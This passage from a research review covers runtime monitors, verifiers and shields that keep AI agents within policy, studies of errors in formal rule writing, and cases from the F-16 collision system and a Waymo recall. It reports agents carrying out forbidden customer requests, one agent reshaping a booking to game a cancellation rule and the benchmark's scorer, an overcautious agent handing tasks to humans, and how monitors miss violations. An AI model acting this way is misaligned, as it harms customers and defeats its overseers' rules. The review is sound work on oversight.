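Agent-C helped the weaker models most, presumably because they broke rules more often without it. It added only a few points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ordinary tasks, but helped more when the simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbids. Sonnet carried out the forbidden request in 5 of 17 such retail tasks without a safety layer, and in none with Agent-C.

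Agent-C's solver solves an easier problem than the tank's algorithm. It allows an action if at least one continuation keeps the rules, even if that continuation depends on favorable tool results. Suppose the rules require an agent to issue a ticket after charging a customer, but allow it to issue one only after a seat check has succeeded. Agent-C would let the agent take the payment first, because a later seat check might succeed. If the flight turns out to be full, the customer has paid and the rules forbid the agent from issuing the ticket. Soteria's verifier would reject a plan with this order, because one path ends with a payment and no ticket.

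ProbGuard, a later system from AgentSpec's developers, builds a probabilistic model of an agent's behaviour from records of earlier runs and warns when a violation becomes likely. Dantas and colleagues report that in one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents still completed 80% of their tasks.

### Blocked calls and unfinished tasks

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found very little benefit from checking tool calls in the same kinds of customer-service task. Their checker was a language model instead of a formula, and the same model also planned each step and wrote the tool calls. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 tasks, running each task three times in each of three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs. The model worked alone, with a checker that lacked the company's policy, or with a checker that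 had the policy in its instructions.

After a rejection, the agent could revise its call. If the checker rejected three versions in a row, the system ran the last one anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a checker. The table compares the agent alone with the agent whose checker had the policy.

| Model and tasks | Completed, alone | Safe success, alone | Completed, checked | Safe success, checked |
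|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Safe success was already close to zero without a checker and was never lower with one, so the low rate is not evidence that blocking unsafe actions ruined otherwise safe work. The checked agents did require more computation, using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes).

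The 94% figure is also hard to interpret. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, where 20.9% of the checked runs, or about 72 of 345, completed the task with at least one violation. Most of this model's retail violations involved identifying details it had made up. A fixed script found them afterwards by comparing the details with the record, but Sah and colleagues say that checkers that only read text struggle to trace where a detail came from. The 94% therefore presumably leaves out many of the violations that the script counted. It also counts every rejected proposal as an interception, even the third rejected in a row, which the system then carried out anyway.

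After nearly 85% of interventions, the agents failed to find a safe alternative and either repeated themselves or stalled. More attempts would not have helped much. When the checker rejected three versions in a row, it gave the same reason each time, and only one of these 28 runs succeeded. Sah and colleagues propose a programmed gate that accepts an identifier only if it appeared in an earlier tool result. This gate would be a rule over the record of calls, like Soteria's rule for refunds.

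Model size alone does not explain the poor results. Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models in this experiment, but it completed 42.1% of retail tasks safely with Agent-C, and 11.3% even without a safety layer. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different simulated customers and counted violations differently.

He and colleagues made a closer comparison by running several safety layers with the same models, tasks and rules. One layer was NeMo Guardrails, set up so that a language model judged each proposed call against the policy. Another was AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules. On the retail tasks, all four models had lower safe success with either of these layers than with none. Some of the differences amount to one or two tasks, but with Claude Opus 4.6, safe success fell from 46.5% to 38.6% with NeMo and 37.7% with AgentSpec. This is better evidence that blocking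 can reduce safe work than the experiment by Sah and colleagues provides, though Agent-C's results show that blocking does not always do so.

### Results with verified plans

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a collection of long tasks that involve files, documents and command lines. Conformance was 100% with every model on every set of tasks. The table shows safe success for the best of four alternatives (one of which was no safety layer), then for Soteria.

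| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The 18.6% on Toolathlon is 8 of 43 tasks. Without a safety layer, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of these tasks, 5 of them without a violation. Soteria therefore gained three safe completions but lost five completions overall. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm breaking the rules does. The most common violations on Toolathlon were skipped precautions that may do no damage, such as writing a file without first checking the folder's contents or not reading the file back afterwards.

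The rule about reading a file back is a liveness property, so the monitor cannot report a breach until the task ends. But the verifier can reject in advance any plan in which a path ends before the agent has read the file back.

Planning costs more when a customer is involved, because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 on average with Soteria and $0.32 without a safety layer. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria reduced the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

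### The plan or the monitor?

To find out which parts of Soteria matter, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks. The first row below comes from their main experiment. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, then the share completed safely.

| Design | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| agent alone | 48% / 34% | 52% / 28% |
| with an unverified plan | 54% / 44% | 58% / 32% |
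| with verification | 56% / 46% | 56% / 32% |
| with sub-plans | 54% / 50% | 62% / 38% |
| with the monitor | 60% / 60% | 62% / 62% |

The monitor accounted for 24 of the 34 points Gemini gained. For GPT-5.4-mini, the first plan and the monitor added 10 points each. Verification added 2 points, equal to one task, for one model and none for the other. Before the monitor was added, 20% of GPT-5.4-mini's runs and 42% of Gemini's contained a violation, even with verified plans and sub-plans.

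The plan may still be necessary. He and colleagues did not test the monitor without a plan, so the last row may partly reflect how well the plan helped agents continue after a block. The nearest substitute for that test is AgentSpec, which reached 50% with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini but let some violations through.

They also did not repeat this analysis with Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks, where Soteria's gain was largest. The plan probably accounts for much of that gain. Without a safety layer, Opus gathered all the information it needed in 23 tasks but then handed the customer to a human employee. With Soteria, it changed the order in every task that required a change. Overall completion rose from 53.5% to 90.4%, and it is hard to see how blocking tool calls could have achieved this for an overcautious agent.

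The main results come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three retries for each plan instead of eight to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% safe success, and AgentSpec averaged 48.0%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so Soteria's advantage in safe success may be small for this model under these conditions. Its advantage in conformance was clearer, 100% compared with 91.2%.

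### What 100% conformance measures

Soteria's monitor blocks calls that break any of 98 formulas, and He and colleagues calculate conformance by counting violations of the same formulas. A correctly programmed monitor should therefore score 100%, or close to it. The result confirms that the software works, but it does not independently test whether the agents followed the airline's policy. If a formula leaves out one of the policy's conditions, the monitor allows calls that the policy forbids, and the score stays at 100%.

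A language model drafted the formulas, and He and colleagues checked them clause by clause against the written policies, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. While auditing the results, they still found and corrected rules that were wrongly encoded or missing. These corrections presumably brought the formulas closer to the policies, but they also partly fitted the formulas to the test tasks. A stricter test would finalize the formulas before testing and have other people judge new runs against the written policy.

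A formula can differ from the policy it is meant to enforce. In one recorded run, an agent without a safety layer changed a booking so that it met one of the airline's conditions for cancellation, then cancelled it. He and colleagues consider this a breach of the policy, although the benchmark's own scoring program gave the agent full marks. Their formula for this condition requires an earlier lookup that shows a qualifying booking. On its own, the formula would accept the same sequence if the agent looked up the booking again after changing it. The formula for flown flights also sets no time limit, so a check made before departure still satisfies it after the plane has left.

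The proof also assumes that every tool does what its contract states. The monitor compares each result with the postcondition and stops the run if they disagree. This would catch a cancellation tool that returned a reservation marked as active, but not a flown-flight check that returned "true" from yesterday's data, because the contract allows "true". The agent would then cancel a reservation that the passenger had partly used, and the run would count as conformant. This is a grounding failure, like the one with the kneeling picker.

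### Agents that click instead of calling tools

Contracts suit tools whose effects are easy to describe, but the effect of a click on a computer screen depends on what is under the pointer. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary desktop software, with a language model as the guard. Before each action, the guard receives the user's instruction, a screenshot with a structured description of the screen, and the proposed action. It classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe.

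They took tasks that the agent could already complete and changed the computer's files or settings so that an easy shortcut would do damage, such as overwriting an unrelated document or giving too many people access to a file. The user's instruction stayed the same and was harmless, and there was always a safe way to complete the task. There were 45 such tasks:

| Outcome | Without a guard | With the best guard |
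|---|---|---|
| completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| neither | 0 | 2 (4.4%) |

The guard reduced unsafe completions by two but did not increase safe ones. In a separate test on 324 single actions, it classified 79.9% correctly, but it did substantially worse on actions from the modified tasks.

The scoring program for each task does use explicit rules, much like Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" conditions, to check afterwards whether particular files, permissions and settings are still as they should be. The guard did not have these rules. They might have helped it, but Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan could write them only because they had planted the dangers themselves. The owner of a real computer would have to say in advance what an agent must leave alone, without knowing which shortcuts the agent might find.

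### How certain the findings are

In their systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues rate the field's main claims on GRADE, a scale from medical research. The lowest rating, "very low", means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They give this rating to the verifier tax and to the claim, based on AgentSpec and Agent-C, that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains.

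Only two of the nine claims reach "moderate". One is that language models usually write formulas with valid syntax, though the formulas may not express what the user intended. The other is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases. Even these ratings may be generous, because Dantas and colleagues start every claim at "high" and lower it from there, whereas the medical guidelines start observational studies at "low". They say that readers who prefer the stricter starting point should lower every rating by one level.

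The review also describes the verifier tax as a reduction in safe success, which the figures from Sah and colleagues do not show. The retail results from He and colleagues fit this description better, but the review's main search ended in May 2026 and did not include Soteria. Adding it would probably not change the ratings much, because its developers ran the tests themselves, again mostly with simulated shop and airline customers. To raise the ratings, Dantas and colleagues call for several laboratories to run the same tasks independently, with tools and data closer to real deployments.

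## Studies of how well people and language models write and read formal rules

If a rule is wrong, neither the safety layer that enforces it nor a proof about that layer can show the error. He and colleagues had to correct some of Soteria's formulas by hand. Most systems have no finished specification to copy from, as Galois argues, so somebody has to write one. Researchers have begun to measure how often people and language models write a formula that differs from what they meant, and how often readers notice the difference.

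### Writing a rule

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed users of linear temporal logic over two years. In the first round, 90 students wrote questions and answered one another's, which supplied material for the later rounds. Three more groups then translated short rules about a panel of coloured lights or the parts of a locomotive. Most of the researchers in these groups worked on formal methods, the field that uses such logics to check systems. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

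| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who reasoned aloud | 24% | 47% |

All three groups made more mistakes when writing formulas than when paraphrasing them. In one question, the red light had to be on at exactly one step, which did not have to be the first. One researcher wrote

F(red ∧ X G ¬red).

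From the inside out, G ¬red means that the light stays off, and X delays this to the next step. The part in brackets therefore means "on now and off for ever afterwards", and F requires this to be true at some step. Now suppose the light does the following:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | on | off | on | off | off |

The part in brackets is true at step 3, so the formula is true even though the light has been on twice. The formula requires only that the light is on at some step and off at every later step. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which also requires the light to be off at every earlier step.

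The researcher presumably read "eventually" as "the first time". Four of the researchers' answers contained this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. If "red" stood for charging a customer's card, an agent could charge it three times and still satisfy a rule meant to allow only one charge.

Another answer to the same question was

(¬red U red) ∧ F(red → X G ¬red).

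Greenman and colleagues explain that the two halves of the formula can refer to different steps at which the light is on. The formula is even weaker than that. Its second half is vacuously true if the light is off at any step, so a light that flashes forever satisfies the whole formula.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out the "always" operator, G. Without it, the warehouse rule occupied → X ¬enter applies only to the first step of the day. If the aisle is empty at that step, the robot can enter occupied aisles for the rest of the day without breaking the rule.

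Students also misunderstood "until". Half of the 57 thought "red until green" could be true even if the green light never came on. Others thought the red light had to go off when the green one came on. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) still introduce the problem with two readings, one in which the red light must go off and one in which it can stay on.

Some wrong formulas are easy to detect. Several students used the operator "after" to join two statements, as in English, but their software applies it to only one. The software silently joined the statements with "and". In one case, the resulting formula required the light to be on at every step and off at the next, which is impossible. A shield computed from this formula would have an empty winning set, so the engineer would notice. The engineer would get no such warning about the formula that allows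 three card charges, because the agent works normally and the monitor reports nothing. The developers of Alloy, the modelling language behind the software, have since agreed to restrict the automatic "and".

The participants could check their syntax but were not supposed to use software to check what a formula allowed, although such software might have caught some mistakes. The students also all came from one course. A follow-up paper, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), extended the work to rules about finite sequences, such as an agent's plan, and again found mistakes among experts.

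### Working out what a rule allows

A reviewer who can translate a formula into English may still not know which behaviours it permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to the operators. For example, F with limits 0 and 10 before "speed > 5" means the speed exceeds 5 at some moment in the first ten seconds.

The study's 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal-methods research groups. Each saw a starting position in a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a rule for the blue team's robots. To win, blue had to avoid the red robots, reach the flag and bring it home. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. They could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. After some practice, each participant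 judged 30 cases and was paid for every correct answer.

On average, they answered 45% correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

The participants were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Suppose a rule requires the robot to be at the flag at some point in the first ten steps and at home at some point in the first twenty. A robot obeys this rule if it fetches the flag and returns, but also if it starts at home, walks to the flag and stays there. Finding the first plan does not rule out the second, and a safety reviewer is mainly looking for plans like the second, which obey the rule without bringing the flag home.

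Siu and colleagues presented the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. Their mistakes therefore cannot all have come from forgetting what the symbols meant.

People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 is perfect). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were slightly less confident when they were wrong. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a small difference among experts, but a reviewer's confidence seems to be a poor guide to whether a rule is safe.

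Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described temporal-logic rules as understandable to people. None of the papers had tested this on anyone but its authors.

The experiment was harder than some real reviews. The participants had just learned the game, had no software to search for losing plans, and faced no consequences for mistakes. Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers examples of what a rule allows, asking them to choose between several rules instead of approving one, and training them to look for ways to break a rule, as auditors do.

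### When the English has several meanings

Greenman and colleagues marked some reasonable answers as wrong. One question used the phrase "will turn on", and some students wrote formulas that required the light to be off first. Eighteen of the 57 students' answers were correct for a reading of the English that the researchers had not intended.

Laws leave many such choices open. For example, the following-distance formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues requires a maximum braking rate for the car ahead. It is a legal question whether a driver may reasonably assume that this maximum is 8 m/s², but the program can't calculate a following distance without a value.

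Even a plain prohibition requires such choices. Suppose a traffic code says that drivers must not pass a stopped school bus while its red lights are flashing. Let *beside* be true when any part of the car is level with the bus, and *flashing* when the bus is stopped with its lights on. An engineer could write either of these formulas:

- **A:** G ¬(beside ∧ flashing)
- **B:** G((flashing ∧ ¬beside) → X ¬(beside ∧ flashing))

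Formula A forbids being next to a flashing bus, while formula B forbids moving alongside one.

| What happens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives past a bus whose lights are already flashing. | broken | broken |
| The lights start while the car is beside the bus. | broken | kept |
| The lights start when the car is 10 metres behind at 14 m/s. | broken | broken |

In the last case, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 24.5 metres to stop, so the driver cannot avoid breaking either rule. A third formula could include an exception for drivers too close to stop, but the engineer would then have to decide how hard a careful driver brakes on a wet road.

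The choice between A and B also changes what a shield would let the car do. Under A, it would never let the car pass a stopped school bus, because the bus's lights might come on while the car was alongside. Under B, it would let the car pass, but only very slowly, so that the car could stop at any point before it was alongside the bus.

The engineer might write "the car waits until the lights stop" as ¬beside U ¬flashing. This formula requires the lights to stop eventually, so if a bus broke down with its lights on, the waiting driver would break the rule. The code also has to specify how slowly a bus must move to count as stopped, and whether the rule applies to traffic on the other side of a central barrier. Even an engineer who knows temporal logic perfectly would have to ask a lawyer or a regulator which formula to use.

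### Translation by language models

Engineers increasingly ask language models to write the formulas. Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck and cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, *Planetarium*, 2024).

The benchmark uses the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes a planning task in two files. The domain file lists the possible actions and their effects, so it serves as an environment model. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Each language model received a domain file and an English description and had to write the problem file. The tasks involved stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms or painting floor tiles.

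Many files can describe the same task. With two blocks, a goal file containing only "a is on b" is equivalent to one that adds "b is on the table", because b cannot be anywhere else. Zuo and colleagues wrote an algorithm to check whether two files describe the same task. It adds every fact the goals imply, represents each file as a network of objects and facts, and checks whether the networks match. They proved that the algorithm is correct. Earlier evaluations often accepted any file that a planner could solve, even if it described a different task.

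The difference between these standards was large for GPT-4o:

| Test of the problem file | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The syntax is valid. | 96.1% |
| A planner can solve the problem. | 94.4% |
| The problem is the one described in English. | 24.8% |

About three quarters of the solvable files therefore described the wrong problem, and a planner would have returned a correct plan for that wrong problem. The higher figure of 34.2%, the best result of any model tested, comes from Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model that Zuo and colleagues had trained on the benchmark's own examples.

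Many of the errors came not from misunderstanding the English but from dividing objects into types, which the block and ball domains do not do. The models presumably added types because many published versions of these domains have them. When Zuo and colleagues ignored this error, accuracy rose considerably. The benchmark tests starting states and goals, not prohibitions, so it is only indirect evidence about safety rules. Since the models date from 2024, the percentages probably underestimate what current models can do. The more lasting finding is that a translation can be wrong even when its syntax is valid and the problem it describes is solvable.

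Newer systems use proofs in the translation. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trains a model with rewards based on a formal verifier's results. The model translates English into an intermediate language, which a fixed, structure-preserving procedure then turns into temporal logic. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns each rule of a company policy into a formal specification. It then writes a program to check the rule, along with a proof that the program matches the specification.

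These methods can eliminate mistakes in the later steps, but the first step, translating English into a formal language, still depends on the model's interpretation. If a model wrongly translated "exactly once" as F(red ∧ X G ¬red), it could still write a program that checked this formula perfectly and prove that the program did so.

### Agreement between translations

When there is no correct answer to compare a formal statement with, one option is to run several checks that are likely to fail in different ways. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes such a procedure for mathematical theorems. A language model compares the formal statement with the original. A model also translates the formal statement back into ordinary language, and this back-translation is compared with the original too. The procedure then tests the statement with numbers and checks whether its proof holds only vacuously.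 A theorem counts as verified only if both comparisons succeed and neither of the other tests fails.

For temporal rules, back-translation alone could miss the mistake about the red light, because "eventually the light is on and then stays off" sounds much like "the light is on once". Testing the formula on the sequence on, off, on, off would expose the mistake, since the formula is true of that sequence even though the light is on twice.

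Company policies need a similar safeguard. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Bayless and colleagues (2025) showed how a language model can translate a policy into SMT-LIB, a standard format for logic solvers, with an English version beside each formal rule. Amazon uses this approach in a commercial service called Automated Reasoning checks. The financial system in *VERAFI* gives its agent such rules as guidance but doesn't check the agent's answers against them afterwards, so the agent can still ignore them.

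A designer can make the translation of sentences into formulas more reliable by having several models, or several runs of one model, translate each sentence. A solver then checks whether the resulting formulas are equivalent. The system accepts the translation if they are and otherwise refers the sentence to a person. This raises soundness, the share of accepted translations that are correct, but reduces coverage, the share of sentences whose translations the system accepts.

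Suppose each translation is correct 80% of the time, and two wrong translations happen to agree one time in ten. The middle column shows the results if the errors are independent. The last column shows the results if 5% of sentences produce the same error in every translation, while each translation is still correct 80% of the time overall.

| Translations that must agree | Coverage and soundness, independent errors | Coverage and soundness, some shared errors |
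|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 80% | 100%, 80% |
| 2 | 64%, 99.4% | 73%, 93% |
| 3 | 51%, over 99.9% | 62%, 92% |

When errors are independent, adding a second translation removes nearly all the mistakes but leaves about a third of the sentences for people to handle. When errors are shared, adding a third translation makes soundness slightly worse, because it removes more correct translations while all the translations still contain the same mistakes on the trap sentences.

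Translations can agree because they share an error. The models that Zuo and colleagues tested consistently added object types that did not belong, and researchers and students shared a mistake about "eventually". Agreement between translations is therefore better evidence when they come from different methods, or when somebody also tests them on example behaviours.

### Rules revised from labelled runs

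People can often tell that an agent has done something wrong even if they could not write a formula that forbids it. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such judgements to revise the rules of AgentSpec, which checks each of an agent's actions separately. *AutoSpec* starts with rules written by experts, recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each type of agent, such as "deletes files" or "is near a danger zone".

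In their main example, the first rule blocks every network call. The program revises it in two rounds:

1. It applies the rule to the recorded runs and finds nine safe ones that the rule would block. All nine download software through a package manager.
2. A logic solver searches for the simplest combination of predicates that separates the mistakes from the other runs, and suggests "uses a package manager".
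3. The program adds this as an exception and keeps the change because the score improves.
4. In the second round, it finds an unsafe run that the rule missed, in which a script read a password and sent it to an outside computer.
5. The solver suggests "reads credentials and contacts an external host", and the program adds this as a second reason to block.

The final step shows how easily a rule can differ from its description. Ma and colleagues define a rule as a condition on a single event, but the script in their example reads the credentials in one event and contacts the host in another. Unless one of the predicates tracks earlier events, the new condition would miss the run that led the program to add it.

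Ma and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are justified with the share of unsafe runs that the rules catch. A perfect score is 1.

| Agents and rules | F1 | False alarms | Unsafe runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| writing code, experts' rules | 0.698 | 31 | 1 |
| writing code, revised rules | 0.980 | 2 | 0 |
| household robots, experts' rules | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| household robots, revised rules | 0.933 | 4 | 3 |

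Ma and colleagues describe these as results on runs that the program had not used to revise the rules. However, the household figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the collection, so they must include runs the program learned from. Both scores also match those the paper gives for the runs used in revision.

In a separate, more informative test, the program learned rules from 70% of the runs, and Ma and colleagues evaluated them on the other 30%. The rules scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for household robots. In the household test, they caught 89% of the unsafe runs, and one alarm in five was false. The code test may also have been too easy, because the safe examples were generated from prompts for operations that would not trigger the security predicates.

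The program can only combine predicates that somebody has already written. It also depends on the labels, which might come from users approving or rejecting an agent's actions. If users routinely approved risky actions without reading them, the program would learn to make exceptions for those actions.

Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners, each with more than a year's experience with machine-learning systems, to compare the revised rules with a language model that classified runs as safe or unsafe. The practitioners rated both from 1 to 5:

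| Question | Revised rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| How easy is it to understand the decision? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy is it to improve the method? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| How far would you trust it in production? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

They preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons, and the other 19 were ties. They said they could see which predicate had caused a decision and propose an exact change, whereas a new instruction to the language model might have unexpected effects elsewhere. One described the model as "prone to hallucinations".

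The practitioners saw one run at a time, with its correct label and an explanation of the decision. They did not have to find an unsafe run that the rules would allow, which is close to the task that participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment usually failed. The ratings are good evidence that engineers find such rules easier to trace and edit than a language model's verdicts, but the experts in Siu and colleagues' experiment were as confident about the rules they misjudged as about those they judged correctly.

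## Records from systems in use

Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with a safety layer that overrides a human pilot instead of an AI agent. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes the controls when the jet is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. Like a learned controller, a pilot is usually much better at flying than the layer but can fail without warning. For example, a hard turn drains blood from the brain, and a pilot who faints may have only seconds before the jet hits the ground.

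### A fighter that pulls itself up

The environment model in the F-16's collision-avoidance system is a database of terrain heights, which the software combines with the aircraft's position and velocity (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, the software continuously compares the jet's predicted path with a profile of the terrain. As soon as the two touch, it rolls the jet until the wings are level, then pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

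To wait until the last moment, the software has to predict the recovery as well as the dive. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and needs one second to roll upright. It loses 100 metres of height during the roll. It then pulls up along an arc. One of the five g's offsets gravity, which leaves about 4 g, or 39.2 m/s², to turn the jet, so the arc has a radius of 200²/39.2, or about 1,020 metres. The jet loses another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or 137 metres, before it is level. The recovery must therefore begin at least 240 metres above flat ground. For a 60-degree dive, the same calculation gives about 680 metres. In Simplex's terms, these heights mark the edge of the recoverable states, and the pull-up is the simple controller.

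Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists three requirements for the system, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the jet lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** The pilot must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation, and the system may act only when a ground collision requires it.
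3. **Prevent collisions.** The system must automatically steer the jet away from the ground.

The system's purpose comes last among its priorities, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues' shield enforces the rule first and then interferes as little as it can. A fighter pilot may spend much of a mission a few seconds from the ground, so a layer that took over early would make low flying impossible. Pilots can also override the system, and they would presumably do so more often if it interrupted them needlessly. However, acting late leaves less room for errors in the terrain data or the predicted path.

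Terrain is unusually easy to model because it stays in place and surveyors can measure it in advance. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) also helped to develop a version that avoids other aircraft, which cannot be mapped in advance. The laboratory reported in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, written before the summer of 2022, that this version had passed flight tests in 2017 but was still not in service. The collision-avoidance algorithm was ready, but it needed a fast, encrypted data link through which each jet could send its position, speed and altitude to the others, and nobody had a suitable one.

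### Saves and a loss

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Neither page is dated, so the second count may be later. The laboratory's article on the congressional report reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest save in July 2020.

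To count a save, someone has to judge what would have happened without the system. Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor called on him to recover, and the jet rolled upright and climbed. The instructor did not know whether the student had woken up in time or the system had acted. A recording from the cockpit display settled the question. According to Lockheed Martin's description of the recording, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder, so he and the system both contributed.

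The Air Force had predicted from past accident rates that the system would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service. By July 2020, reviewers had already credited it with saving more than that. The system may work better than expected, but reviewers may also be counting some recoveries that a pilot would have managed alone.

Before the system entered service, the laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If service conditions matched the tests and each pull-up were an independent trial, the true failure rate would be below about one in 560 pull-ups, at 95% confidence. This estimate covers only the dangers that the test programme included.

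An F-16 equipped with Auto GCAS crashed and was destroyed in South Korea in May 2023. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), part of its electrical supply failed 11 seconds after take-off. In less than 30 seconds the pilot lost the navigation system, Auto GCAS and the horizon lines on his main display. He was flying in cloud, his two remaining horizon instruments disagreed, and he could not tell which way was up. He ejected safely at 710 feet. Investigators never found the source of the electrical fault.

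The fault disabled both the safety layer and the instruments that would have helped the pilot manage without it, at the same moment. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* identified the same weakness in Simplex. A proof that the pull-up clears the terrain applies only while the computer has power.

The laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal crashes into terrain. The 11 credited saves are too few to test this, since a single failure would put the observed success rate at 92%. Whether the Korean crash counts as a failure depends on which crashes the system is meant to prevent. Lockheed Martin says it is meant to prevent crashes of undamaged aircraft, which would exclude a jet with an electrical fault.

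### An exception that outranked the rule

Driverless taxis have to obey rules that are harder to connect to sensor readings than "do not hit the ground". On 22 September 2025, a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came upon a school bus in Atlanta that was letting children off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car stopped in a side street, then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

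On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation, which involves two parts of the software. One is designed to keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The other predicts what other road users intend to do. After Waymo changed the prediction method in an August 2025 software release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

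In the style of the hospital robot's rules, the behaviour looks like this:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| flashing ⇒ O(stay) | If a stopped school bus has its lights flashing, the car must stay where it is. |
| blocking ⇒ O(move) | If the car is blocking a priority vehicle, it must move. In the recalled software, this took priority. |

The second duty existed before August, but the problem appeared only with the new release. The old prediction method had apparently not set "blocking" to true in front of a loading bus, so the wrong priority had no effect. Engineers could have missed the conflict if they tested only the new predictions, or if they tested the priorities with the old predictions. The program by Neufeld and colleagues that derives the duties for every combination of labels would have included the case where both conditions are true, but somebody would still have had to notice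 that the result was wrong.

Waymo fixed the fault by changing the software so that the car no longer ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. It installed the new software between 5 and 17 November. Its engineers had traced the fault in October while analysing an increase in such incidents. Waymo knew of no collisions and reported that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people had kept working throughout. A safety layer that enforces only safe distances, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does, might therefore not have intervened.

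The table is a reconstruction, because Waymo has disclosed an order of priorities but not its internal rule design. The filing does not mention a formal specification or a shield. The recall is therefore evidence that a wrong priority can reach thousands of vehicles, but not that a formal safety layer failed.

### A wrong answer from a person

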